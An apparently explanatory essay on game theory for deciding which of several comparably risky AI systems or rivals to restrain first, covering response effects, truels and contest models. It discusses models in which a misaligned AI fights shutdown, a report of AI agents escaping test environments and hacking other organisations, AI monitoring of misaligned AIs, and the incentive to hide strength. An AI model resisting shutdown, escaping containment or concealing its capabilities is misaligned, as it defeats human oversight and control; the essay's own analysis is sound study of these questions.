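# Choosing which of several comparably risky AI systems to restrain first

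## Why might the riskiest AI system be the wrong one to restrain first?

To restrain an AI system is to disable it, limit it, delay it or raise its costs. When several systems are about equally dangerous and nobody can restrain them all at once, a government or a rival has to pick one to start with. Starting with the most dangerous may be a mistake, because the systems still running may behave differently once it drops out, and may become more dangerous than they were. This concern comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

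A case from 2026 illustrates the problem. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, then the most capable publicly available AI model, and Mythos 5, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had never released freely. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everybody. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials were worried about a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, but other models on the market, including GPT-5.5 from its main competitor, OpenAI, could already do what the technique made Fable 5 do. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the order did not cover GPT-5.5, which The Next Web called the best option left. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as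 Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

When customers lost access to Fable 5, companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Japan was hinting it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, and Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described an opening for the Chinese developer Zhipu. None of these reports measured harm, so it remains unclear whether the order made anyone safer. That depends on how dangerous Fable 5 was and on how dangerous its replacements became with the extra users.

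### The rule and a worked example

An actor is anything that someone can restrain and that can respond, such as an AI model, the company that develops it, a state or an armed group. An actor's own risk is the harm expected from it if the other actors don't change. The response effect of a restraint is the change it causes in the other actors' risk. Remaining risk is the total risk from the actors still active after the restraint, including response effects. The actor to restrain first is then the one whose restraint leaves the lowest remaining risk.

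Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are running, and an authority can remove one now and the other only later. On a common scale of harm per month, A poses a risk of 12 and B a risk of 10. If the authority removes A, many of A's users and resources pass to B, and B's risk rises to 15. If it removes B, A gains less, and its risk rises only to 13. The authority should therefore remove B first, even though A is riskier, because this leaves a total risk of 13 instead of 15. Removing either system is better than leaving both running, which keeps the total at 22. But if the remaining system's risk would rise above 22 whichever one was removed first, the authority would do better to leave both alone until it could act on both.

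Write *a* and *b* for the two own risks, *x* for the rise in B's risk when A goes, and *y* for the rise in A's risk when B goes. Removing A leaves *b* + *x*, and removing B leaves *a* + *y*. A should therefore go first only if *a* − *b* is larger than *x* − *y*. In the example the gap in own risk is 2 and the gap in response effects is 5 − 1 = 4, so the response effects win. Here is the same calculation for other values of A's own risk, with B at 10 and the response effects unchanged:

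| A's own risk | Remaining risk if A goes first | Remaining risk if B goes first | Better first target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 11 | B |
| 12 | 15 | 13 | B |
| 14 | 15 | 15 | no difference |
| 16 | 15 | 17 | A |
| 20 | 15 | 21 | A |

The authority can ignore response effects of this size when A is twice as risky as B, but they are its only basis for choosing when the two are equally risky. A ranking by own risk therefore helps least when systems are comparably risky, particularly if the tests behind it are too coarse to distinguish a risk of 12 from a risk of 10. But response effects are also hard to estimate, and a bad estimate can lead the authority to restrain the wrong system first. If B's risk would really have risen by 2 rather than 5, removing A would have left a risk of 12, and the authority should have started with A.

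The better order also depends on the wait between the two removals. The order affects only the harm done during that wait, unless the surviving system uses the time to put itself out of reach. Suppose the survivor needs two months to take over what the other system left behind, and its harm then jumps to its higher level. Removing A first is better for the first two months, when B would do 10 a month and A would do 12. Removing B first is better after that, when A would do 13 a month and B would do 15. The total harm is the same under either order at four months. An authority that expects to remove the second system sooner than that should begin with A, the riskier one, and an authority that expects a longer wait should begin with B.

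The figures 15 and 13 are the levels at which the survivor settles once everyone has finished adjusting. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be far worse than an inspection of each actor would suggest. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower number, or 2 if the two tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so it drops. The other then does better at 5, and the undercutting continues until both are at 0, the only equilibrium. Yet neither agent's payoff is ever more than 4 points away from what humans want, and with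 more quality levels the relative difference can be made as small as one likes, so someone who examined either agent by itself would find very little wrong with it.

### Shutdown models with a single AI

The best-known models of switching off an AI can't address which system to restrain first, because they contain only one AI and one human side. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to the human, acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 3, because a rational human blocks the bad case, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models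 and the Confrontation Question*, instead studies a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. He argues that peace with a human authority cannot be an equilibrium if the AI loses nothing by seizing control. Neither model includes a second system to restrain, or one that could respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that their robot could stand for "the sum total of all AI systems", but treating all the systems as one player leaves out any rivalry among them. Two later variants, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), change what each side knows but still have only two players.

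Saklakov's formula can be used to estimate roughly how a second AI would change the incentive to fight. In the formula, an AI collects one unit of reward per time step and faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step. It can fight to end that threat for good, which takes a one-time sacrifice of reward. If it values each step at 99% of the one before and the chance of shutdown is 1%, it will fight when the sacrifice is below about 49 units. Now suppose, as an illustration that is not in Saklakov's paper, that there are two such AIs, and that the shutdown of A leads B to raise its estimate of its own chance of shutdown from 1% to 5%. The threshold for B then rises to about 82 units. B is now readier to fight, though only its estimate of the shutdown risk has changed. Saklakov keeps the incentive fixed, noting only that it might grow if the AI expected an attack, and leaves the case of several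 AIs to future work.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models rival AIs that want what humans produce and are too strong for humans to punish. If people can move between the AIs' domains, heavy theft drives them away and leaves less to steal later, so every AI takes less. If there is only one AI and people cannot escape it, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, but they fare worse than under competition. Removing one of two such AIs can therefore raise what the survivor takes. This result depends on the AIs competing. Saklakov raises the possibility that they might collude against humans, in which case removing either could weaken the other and the response effect would be negative.

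An AI may also help restrain the others by monitoring them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), monitors can come from the AI population itself, and their chance of catching a misaligned variant falls in proportion to the misaligned share of that population. If two of ten AIs are misaligned, and the detection rate would be 80% with only aligned monitors, the actual rate is 64%. Halting four of the aligned AIs lowers it to 53%. An AI that poses a moderate risk itself but does useful monitoring would therefore be a poor first target.

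### What to restrain, and how hard

Anyone ranking the targets first has to decide whether a target is a model, a company or a state's whole programme. The June order targeted two models and left the rest of Anthropic's running, so the remaining risk included Anthropic's other products as well as its competitors'. A few months earlier, Axios noted, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the whole company a supply-chain risk. A government that withheld advanced chips from another country would be acting on a programme, and other states as well as firms would respond. The choice of unit can change the ranking. If one company has a single model with an own risk of 12 and another has three models at 5 each, and those risks add up, the first company has the riskiest model but the second is riskier overall, with a total of 15.

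Restraints also differ in strength. Removal stops the actor altogether, as the June order did to Fable 5 until the government lifted it on 30 June. A handicap leaves the actor running under a limit or burden. The US order barring the Chinese developer DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems is a handicap, since DeepSeek's free chatbot still ranks among the most downloaded apps. The order has been public since October 2026, according to Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems*. A delay postpones something the actor was about to do, such as the full public launch of GPT-5.6.

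A weaker restraint affects its target less and often provokes a smaller response from everyone else. Suppose a handicap in the example halves A's risk to 6 and raises B's only to 11. The total remaining risk is 17, worse than the 15 left by removing A. But if removing A would have raised B's risk to 20, the handicap would leave less risk. The rule applies to choosing between restraints as well as between targets.

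### Two kinds of chooser

So far, the authority choosing which system to restrain has been one that wants to minimise total harm and has no stake of its own. The European Commission is fairly close to this. In December 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, it was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents from each company had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. An authority that can act against both developers at once doesn't have to choose which to act against first, at least until it decides on penalties. Governments are seldom so detached. When the US government restricted Fable 5, it was also a customer in dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use Claude.

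A rival system trying to win, or at least to survive, counts only the harm that reaches it. The choice in the example changes if a third system, C, decides whether to disable A or B. C bears half of any harm A does, because the two compete for the same users, but only a fifth of B's. If C disables A, B's harm rises to 15 and C bears 3 of it. If C disables B, A's harm rises to 13 and C bears 6.5. C will therefore disable A, which leaves everybody else bearing 12 instead of the 6.5 they would bear if the authority disabled B.

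So a rival and an authority can correctly pick different targets from the same numbers. C's calculation is still too simple because it treats the survivor's attention as fixed. Once A is gone, B may have nobody left to fight but C, and C should allow for that before choosing. Game theorists call this situation a truel, a three-player duel in which each player chooses whom to shoot at.

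## In a three-way fight, whom should each side disable first?

In a truel, three players shoot at one another until only one remains, and each wants to be the survivor. Shooting stands for any attempt to disable a rival. A player's hit rate is the chance that its shot removes the opponent it aims at. This rate is the same against either opponent, and all the players know all three rates. Versions of the game differ mainly in who fires when and whether a player may fire into the air.

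The truel started as a puzzle. Hubert Phillips published a version in 1937, but later writers usually cite the one in Clark Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes* (1946). The economist Martin Shubik used the game in 1954 to ask whether the fittest necessarily survive, and he named it in the 1960s. D. Marc Kilgour worked out its equilibria in papers from 1972, 1975 and 1978, and he and Steven Brams surveyed the variants in *The Truel* in 1997.

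### Why the weakest player may miss on purpose

In the best-known case, A always hits, B hits two times in three and C hits one time in three. They take turns firing in the order C, B, A. C can aim at A or B, or fire into the air.

Comparing these options means working back from the duel each one leads to. Suppose the player who fires first in a duel has hit rate *x* and the other has *y*. The first player wins at once with probability *x*, and with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) both miss and the duel starts over. The first player's overall chance of winning is therefore *x*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*), the same formula used in Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*. C wins 3/7 of its duels with B if C fires first. If B fires first, C wins only 1/7, which matches the worked solution *3-way shootout*. Against A, C wins 1/3 of the time if it fires first and never if it fires second.

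Suppose C fires into the air. A would rather face C than B at the end, so B expects to be A's next target and shoots at A. B hits with probability 2/3, and C then shoots first in a duel with B, which C wins with probability 3/7. If B misses, A removes B, and C has one shot at A, which hits with probability 1/3. C's overall chance of winning is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%.

If C aims at A, it hits one time in three, but B then fires first in the duel and C wins only 1/7 of the time. If C misses, its chance of winning is 25/63, the same as if it had fired into the air. Its overall chance is 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, about 31%. Aiming at B is worse, because if C hits, A fires next and never misses. C's overall chance is then 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, about 26%.

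So C should miss on purpose. Its chance of surviving is then 25/63, compared with 24/63 for B and 14/63 for A, so the worst shot is the most likely to survive and the best shot the least likely. This result depends on C being allowed to pass. If every player has to shoot at someone, C aims at A, and the chances of surviving become 54% for B, 31% for C and 15% for A.

Passing helps C because A and B then fight each other, and C gets the first shot at whichever survives. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) also cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's point that an opponent has no need to shoot back at someone who passes. If A never misses and B hits more than about 38% of the time, C should pass regardless of its own accuracy. If B is less accurate than that, C may do better to help B remove A.

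### Three nearly equal players

Comparably dangerous rivals would have hit rates closer together than 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and they don't usually take turns in a fixed order. Shubik's version of the truel suits them better, because a random draw picks which survivor fires before each shot. Suppose the players are A, B and C, from most to least accurate. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, find a single equilibrium, in which each player aims at the stronger of its two opponents. A aims at B, while B and C both aim at A, because each would rather meet the weaker opponent in the final duel. Nobody gains by firing into the air, since passing doesn't secure the first shot in that duel, as it can when turns are fixed.

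The winning chances follow in two steps. The first hit comes from A with chance *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), and it removes B. Otherwise it comes from B or C, and it removes A. Under the random draw, each player's chance of winning the duel that follows is its share of the two hit rates, so A beats C with chance *a*/(*a* + *c*). Multiplying these together gives:

- A survives with chance *a*²/((*a* + *b* + *c*)(*a* + *c*)).
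- B survives with chance *b*/(*a* + *b* + *c*).
- C survives with chance *c*(2*a* + *c*)/((*a* + *b* + *c*)(*a* + *c*)).

| Hit rates of A, B and C | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 17% | 33% | 49% |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.30 | 43% | 28% | 29% |

Shubik's own example used accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral calculate the survival chances for accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 under all eight combinations of targets. Their equilibrium result matches the formulas, and their calculation also shows how the players reach it. If A and B both start by aiming at C, and C aims at B, A survives 58% of the time and C only 7%. C does slightly better by switching to A, and B then gains six percentage points by switching to A as well.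 These switches reduce A's chance to 24%, which A can raise to 29% by switching from C to B. After that, no player can gain by switching alone.

In the first row of the table, A leads C by two hundredths, and this cuts A's chance of surviving by about half. If the three were exactly equal and each picked its target at random, each would survive a third of the time. Once A is very slightly ahead, B and C both aim at it. A is then the first to go two times in three, and it wins about half of the duels it reaches, so it survives with chance about 1/6. B is the first to go one time in three and survives with chance 1/3. Nobody aims at C until only two players remain, so C survives with chance 1/2. Ferguson derives the same limits of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The size of the lead hardly matters among near-equals, because the other two aim at A first even when its lead is tiny.

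Yet B has very little reason to aim at A first. Suppose the hit rates are 0.52 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.50 for C. If B aimed at C instead, B's own chance would fall only from 33.3% to 33.0%, while A's would double to 34% and C's would drop from 49% to 33%. A small consideration outside the game, such as a grudge, an easier shot or a promise from A, could outweigh that difference. The advice to hit the strongest is therefore correct for near-equal players but not robust, and an observer who knew only the hit rates could easily predict the wrong target.

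A large enough lead protects the leader. Under these rules, A is more likely to survive than C only if its hit rate is more than about 2.4 times C's and well above B's. Toral and Amengual found that over a league of truels, with hit rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best shots still win most often. Adding players makes the leader less likely to survive. If four near-equal players each aim at the strongest opponent left, the strongest player's chance of surviving is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 4%.

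The leader also does better when a defeated player joins the winner's side. Toral and Amengual study a version in which three people try to persuade one another, and whoever is persuaded then argues for the new opinion. If A, B and C have rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, A's opinion prevails 39% of the time, B's 38% and C's 23%. For near-equal players, their formulas give 25%, 33% and 42%, so being slightly ahead is still a handicap, but a smaller one. This version is closer to a market in which customers or staff move to whichever company beat their old one.

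### Firing order, simultaneous fire and limited bullets

A fixed shooting order makes the near-equal case even more lopsided. With hit probabilities of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, C passes until A or B is eliminated and then gets the first shot at the survivor, so it has a 66% chance of surviving. Of A and B, whichever shoots first has about a 23% chance and the other 11%. A's slight lead makes no noticeable difference, since B would shoot at A anyway. Ferguson reports that with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, when either A or B may come first, A survives 33% of the time, B 19% and C 48%.

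The weakest player's advantage depends on its strategy. In *Truels and strategies for survival*, Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) simulated a million fixed-order games for each combination of hit rates, with the strongest player never missing. The weakest player was the favourite over a much wider range of rates when it always passed than when it always aimed at the strongest. When it picked a target at random, as it might if it didn't know who was stronger, it was the favourite only in a narrow range, and the middle player was the favourite most often.

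Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, analyse three-way fights between players who never miss. Each player wants above all to survive, then wants as few opponents as possible to survive, and dislikes one opponent more than the other. Each may fire once per round and has as many bullets as there are rounds. If the players fire simultaneously over several rounds, no equilibrium leaves anybody alive, because any two who survive one round will shoot each other in the next. With a single round, one player may survive, but only if there is a player whom each opponent dislikes less than their other opponent.

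When the same perfect shots fire in turn, exactly one survives if each has at least two bullets. Who survives can depend on the number of bullets. Suppose player 1 most dislikes player 2, who most dislikes player 3, who most dislikes player 1, and they fire in that order. Player 1 survives if each has an odd number of bullets, and player 3 survives if the number is even. With one bullet each, two players can survive, because the last to fire threatens another player, who may shoot them before their turn.

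*Quantum two and three person duels* describes the reluctance to fire as clearest when none of the three players ever misses, because whoever removes one opponent gives the other a free shot. In Bossert and colleagues' game, however, all three holding fire is never an equilibrium, because each would like fewer rivals. But if the players fire simultaneously and can make binding agreements, no player or pair can be sure of doing better than if all three held fire. Even without enforcement, a player who alone breaks an agreement to hold fire gains little when there are several rounds, because it removes one opponent and then dies in a duel with the other. If the players cared only about their own survival, and not about how many others lived, all three could keep firing into the air indefinitely.

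### An equilibrium that favours the strongest

Game theorists recently constructed an equilibrium in which the strongest player survives most often. In their example, A never misses, B hits 90% of the time and C hits 80%, and they fire in the order B, A, C. If all three pass in a row, the game ends and nobody wins. B and A both pass, so C must shoot or get nothing. C aims at B with probability 82% and at A with probability 18%. If C hits B, A eliminates C with the next shot.

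A wins 75% of the time in this equilibrium, B 17% and C 8%. The same rules also allow the usual equilibrium, in which A and B shoot at each other and C passes. In that one, A wins 2% of the time, B 17% and C 81%.

C is willing to aim at B, even though hitting B means certain death for C, because of how B responds to a miss. If C shoots at B and misses, B then fires at A with a probability of about 45%, which is what C wants. If C shoots at A and misses, B goes back to passing. These responses leave C indifferent between its two targets. In effect, A and B cooperate to make C do the shooting, without any agreement.

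This shows that being the strongest doesn't always make a player everyone's target, but I would not expect to see the pattern often outside a model. It requires B and C to randomise in exactly the right proportions and react to who aimed at whom, and it requires the rule that ends the game after three passes. When a truel has several equilibria, the hit rates alone don't determine which opponent each player should fear.

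### Hiding strength

If players aim at their strongest rival, each wants to look weaker than it is. Suppose A, B and C have hit rates of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and a random draw decides who takes each shot. If B and C wrongly believe that A's rate is 0.49, they aim at each other, while A, who knows the true rates, aims at B. Nobody shoots at A until only two players are left, and A's chance of survival rises from 17% to 51%.

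Players can also make themselves actually weaker. Ferguson lets them choose their hit rates one after another before the game begins, each seeing the earlier choices. Under the random draw, the first picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks a rate just under 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, respectively. All three are free to choose perfect accuracy, but two choose about half that. If the first picked anything above 0.5, the other two would pick rates just below it, leaving the first with a 1/6 chance.

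With a fixed order in which the weakest fires first, the chosen accuracies change to about 0.20, 0.47 and 1. The last chooser, who takes perfect accuracy, does best with 42%. Being strongest is an advantage here because the others are much less accurate.

Dorraki and colleagues describe an example from legal studies in which the strongest party to a dispute over legislation hires lobbyists and buys advertisements to present itself as a victim who needs help. An AI developer has a similar reason to play down its lead if its rivals or regulators go after the most capable company, but it also has reason to play up that lead to customers and investors.

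Repeated fights make a player's strength harder to hide, but also harder to judge. *Game theory question* (Prismattic, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a month of daily truels among people who hit 50%, 80% or 100% of the time and can see only one another's past records. Prismattic asks on which days a perfect shot should miss deliberately, and nobody in the discussion solved the problem. One commenter noted that a deliberate miss looks the same as an honest one, so the record understates the skill of anyone who has been missing on purpose. Others would know this too, and might suspect a player whose record was unusually poor.

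### When nobody has to be eliminated

In a truel, a shot either removes its target or does nothing. Rivals in business or crime can instead weaken each other gradually and divide their efforts between opponents. Dubovik and Parakhonyak's *Drugs, guns, and targeted competition* (2014) models three players who each decide separately how hard to compete against each rival. They had drug wars in mind but suggest that the approach also fits companies, political parties and armies.

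In this model, the outcome depends on how much the players care about the future. Short-sighted players compete for what they can gain now, and the two weaker ones eventually lose to the strongest. If the players are far-sighted enough, each concentrates on its strongest opponent. The strongest then loses power and the other two gain it until all three are about equally powerful, and all of them stay in the game.

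Far-sighted rivals all attack the leader, as in the random-draw truel. In the truel the leader usually dies, but far-sighted rivals only bring it down to their own level, after which they have no reason to single it out. An outsider who restrains the leader of three far-sighted rivals may therefore only hasten something they would do themselves, whereas among short-sighted rivals outside restraint may be all that prevents the leader from taking over. The outsider would need to know which kind of rivals it was dealing with, and might not be able to tell from their short-run behaviour.

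### What people do in truels

Laboratory experiments support one half of the theory better than the other. *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel* (Hartman, 1970) came from a group at Michigan State University that included Steven Cole and James Phillips. Each of three players started with a number of points. On every move, each player secretly chose an opponent and destroyed one of that opponent's points, and the last player with points won. The group's mathematical model assumed that everyone attacks the stronger of the two opponents.

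The two weaker players quite consistently attacked the strongest, which takes away the leader's advantage. The strongest player didn't always attack the stronger of its two opponents. Its choice varied with how the points were divided among the three, so the model failed to fit some of the data. The experiment could not show whether the weakest player would have passed, because the rules required everyone to attack. *Uelative Conflict* (Cole, 1970) used the same kind of game to study how payoffs, the distribution of strength and alliances affect cooperation. "Uelative" is the group's name for a conflict in which at most one party can win.

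Willis and Long (1967), in *An experimental simulation of an internation truel*, did allow people to hold fire. Twenty-four groups of three played for up to 50 turns, with each person representing an equally strong nation. An attack always eliminated its victim, but the victim could make one more decision first, so it could retaliate.

Somebody attacked in 18 of the 24 groups, and 90% of first attacks came within the first five turns. Every first attack set off at least one more within a turn or two, and no group ended with two survivors. Aggressive players always failed. Players who never attacked survived half the time when everyone knew who had attacked and how many turns there would be, and never when they knew neither. A first strike among equals rarely left the attacker better off. But the other six groups stayed peaceful, which should not happen under Bossert and colleagues' analysis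 if players want their rivals gone. Perhaps some participants were content for everyone to survive. The rule that a victim could hit back probably also made peace easier.

Elections provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because a candidate who attacks one rival pays for the advertisement but shares the benefit with the others. If an attack takes six points of support from its target and they split equally among the other candidates, the attacker in a three-way race gains three points, and the third candidate gains three without spending anything. In a two-way race, the attacker could gain all six.

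In Stergios Skaperdas and Bernard Grofman's 1995 model of negative campaigning with three candidates, nobody attacks the weaker of two opponents, so every attack either targets the front-runner or comes from the front-runner, much as in the truel. Amit Gandhi, Daniela Iorio and Carly Urban later compared US primary elections with different numbers of candidates. Candidates in two-way races were more than twice as likely to run negative advertisements as those in larger races, and they became even less likely to do so as the field grew. Two-way and crowded races differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if candidates dislike paying for attacks that benefit other rivals.

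Possibly nobody will restrain A, even if B and C both want it gone, because each may prefer to let the other do it and benefit without acting. C follows this reasoning when it fires into the air in the fixed-order truel.

### What the truel leaves out

Suppose that each missed shot in a truel endangers bystanders, whom the basic model leaves out. If players A, B and C have hit rates of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and each shooter is drawn at random, a truel produces about 1.9 misses on average before one player remains. An authority that removes one player at the outset lowers the average to 0.98 misses by removing A, 0.96 by removing B or 0.94 by removing C. The choice makes little difference, but removing C, the player whom neither opponent wants to shoot, is slightly better because the two best shots finish their duel soonest.

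This authority also differs from the players because it isn't a target. It doesn't have to consider who will attack it next, so the main reason for attacking the strongest player first doesn't apply to it. An authority that a surviving player could attack would have to reason partly as C does.

Partial restraint is also missing, and it can backfire when the players are nearly equal. Suppose that, instead of removing A, somebody reduces its hit rate from 0.52 to 0.49. A is now the weakest of the three, so B and C target each other. A's chance of survival rises from 17% to 49%, while B's falls from 33% to 17% and C's from 49% to 33%. Weakening the leader to just below its rivals would thus help it, and the rivals would do better to leave it alone.

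Lastly, a truel omits the possibility that removing one player makes a survivor more dangerous. The survivors aim at new targets, but they shoot no better and no more often than before. In the earlier example of three AI systems, the survivor did become more dangerous, and C disabled A because little of B's harm fell on C. If the survivor instead directed all its harm at C, C would bear 15 after disabling A and 13 after disabling B, so it should disable B, the less dangerous of the two. A truel can't produce that reversal because it fixes each player's strength in advance, whereas players in a contest of effort choose how hard to fight.

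## When does restraining one rival make the others more dangerous?

In a contest, rivals put effort, such as money, computing power, staff or weapons, into winning a prize or a larger share of it. Each rival decides how much effort to make based on how much the others are making, so restraining one also changes how much the others make. This response effect may cancel some or all of the gain from the restraint, or add to it.

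The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer named the two kinds of response in a 1985 article about firms that compete in more than one market. Activities are strategic substitutes if the others do more when one actor does less, and strategic complements if the others also do less. Which applies depends on whether one firm's aggression makes a little extra aggression more or less profitable for its competitors. If a firm produces more, the price falls and its competitors gain less from producing more, so output decisions are usually substitutes. If it cuts its price, its competitors usually gain more from cutting theirs, so prices are usually complements.

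Suppose A and B each do 8 units of something harmful, and an authority limits A to 4. If B adds half a unit for every unit A gives up, B rises to 10 and the total falls from 16 to 14, which is half the expected reduction. If B instead drops half a unit for every unit A gives up, B falls to 6 and the total falls to 10, so cutting A by 4 reduces the total by 6. The restraint backfires only if the other systems together add more than the restrained system gives up. A single rival would have to add more than one unit for every unit given up, but with four rivals, a third of a unit each is enough.

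### A contest that works like a lottery

In a standard contest model from the economist Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and nobody gets back what they spent. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies this kind of model to lawsuits, lobbying, elections and wars. The chance of winning can also represent a share of the prize, which suits companies dividing a market.

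Suppose a prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs 1. If a rival's opponents together spend *O* and the total is *T*, an extra unit of effort raises the rival's chance of winning at the rate *O*/*T*². The rival does best to keep spending until this rate falls to 1, the cost of a unit. At that point *T* is √*O*, and the rival's own effort is √*O* − *O*. With three equal rivals, each spends 2/9, or 0.222, because the other two then spend 4/9 and √(4/9) − 4/9 is 2/9. The total is 2/3.

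Now suppose an authority removes one of the three. If the others did not respond, total effort would fall by 2/9, to 4/9. But each of them raises its effort to 1/4, which brings the total to 1/2 and cancels a quarter of the reduction. If harm is proportional to effort, the removal still helps, but it reduces harm by less than the removed rival's share.

The loss grows quickly with the number of rivals:

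| Equal rivals at the start | Effort of each | Total effort | Total after removing one | Share of the direct gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | close to 0 | none (the gain doubles) |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.889 | 88% |

Removing one of ten rivals barely reduces their total spending, but removing one of two leaves the other with no reason to spend anything, so the total falls to zero. If an authority starts with three rivals, its second removal reduces total spending three times as much as its first.

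These figures are based on harm rising in proportion to effort. If harm grows faster than effort, perhaps because a system with twice the resources can do four times the damage, removing a rival can increase total harm. For example, if each rival's harm is the square of its effort, four equal rivals do 0.141 of harm in total. The three left after a removal do 0.148, because each puts more effort into winning the same prize. Removing another lowers the total to 0.125.

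Handicapping a rival is less efficient than removing it, because the others offset a larger share of the reduction. Suppose the authority raises the cost of effort by half for one of three equal rivals. In Corchón's equilibrium for rivals with unequal costs, the handicapped rival cuts its effort from 0.222 to 0.082, and the other two raise theirs to 0.245 each, for a total of 0.571. The target's effort falls by 0.141 but the total falls by only 0.095, so the others offset about a third of the reduction, compared with a quarter under removal. If the cost rises by just 10%, they offset 38%. The share they offset is largest for the first cuts and shrinks as the target's effort falls. Doubling the target's cost cuts its effort to zero, which has the same effect as removing it.

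The formula √*O* − *O* also shows why comparably strong rivals tend to offset a restraint. A rival's effort rises until its opponents' total effort reaches 1/4, where it spends exactly as much as all of them together, and falls after that. A rival with less than half of the total effort therefore spends more when the others cut back, while a rival with more than half spends less. When three or more rivals are about equal, none of them has half, so all of them treat effort as a substitute. Corchón notes more generally that this reply is neither always increasing nor always decreasing, so labeling a contest "substitutes" or "complements" requires knowing who is ahead.

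### Favourites and underdogs

Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that when two rivals are unequal, the favourite, the one more likely to win, treats efforts as complements, while the underdog treats them as substitutes. Kirkegaard's *Log-Supermodular Contests* (2024) extends this result to a wide family of contests in which luck affects the outcome, provided that luck works the same way for both sides.

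Suppose effort costs the favourite 1 per unit and the underdog 1.5. In a lottery contest for a prize of 1, the favourite exerts 0.24 units of effort and the underdog 0.16, so the favourite wins 60% of the time. An authority can raise either rival's cost per unit by 0.5.

If the authority handicaps the underdog, raising its cost to 2, the underdog's effort falls to 0.111 and the favourite's to 0.222. If it handicaps the favourite, raising its cost to 1.5, the two become equals and each puts in 0.167, which is a good deal less than before for the favourite and slightly more for the underdog. Total effort is 0.333 either way, but the favourite's chance of winning is two in three if the underdog is handicapped and one in two if the favourite is. The choice of target therefore matters to an authority that cares who ends up in control, but not to one that counts only total effort.

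When the underdog gets weaker, both sides work less, which Kirkegaard calls collective discouragement. When the favourite gets stronger, the gap in effort widens and the favourite becomes still more likely to win. These results give the direction of the responses but not their size, and total effort can rise or fall when rivals become less equal. The results also weaken when the two sides face different kinds of luck, as when one product developer gambles on unusual ideas and the other improves existing ones. The favourite may then stop treating efforts as complements. In *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, Kirkegaard (2023) found that efforts are always substitutes in a related model where rivals don't know each other's characteristics, as long as they have the same technology.

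### When the highest effort wins outright

In a lottery contest, even a small effort gives some chance of winning, whereas in an all-pay auction the highest effort wins for certain and all other effort is wasted, as when losing bidders must still pay their bids. A competition in which the first company to reach some level of capability takes the whole market would be close to an all-pay auction. A market in which several companies keep some customers is closer to a lottery.

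Rivals in an all-pay auction choose their effort at random, because an opponent who knew a rival's effort could win by exerting slightly more. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 1 each pick an effort at random between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. Three equal rivals who all behave alike average 1/3 each. Expected total effort is 1 in both cases, because competition drives each rival's expected profit to zero, which makes the group's expected effort equal to the value of the prize. Removing one of three equal rivals therefore leaves expected total effort unchanged. The two survivors' extra effort cancels the entire reduction, whereas in the lottery it cancelled a quarter.

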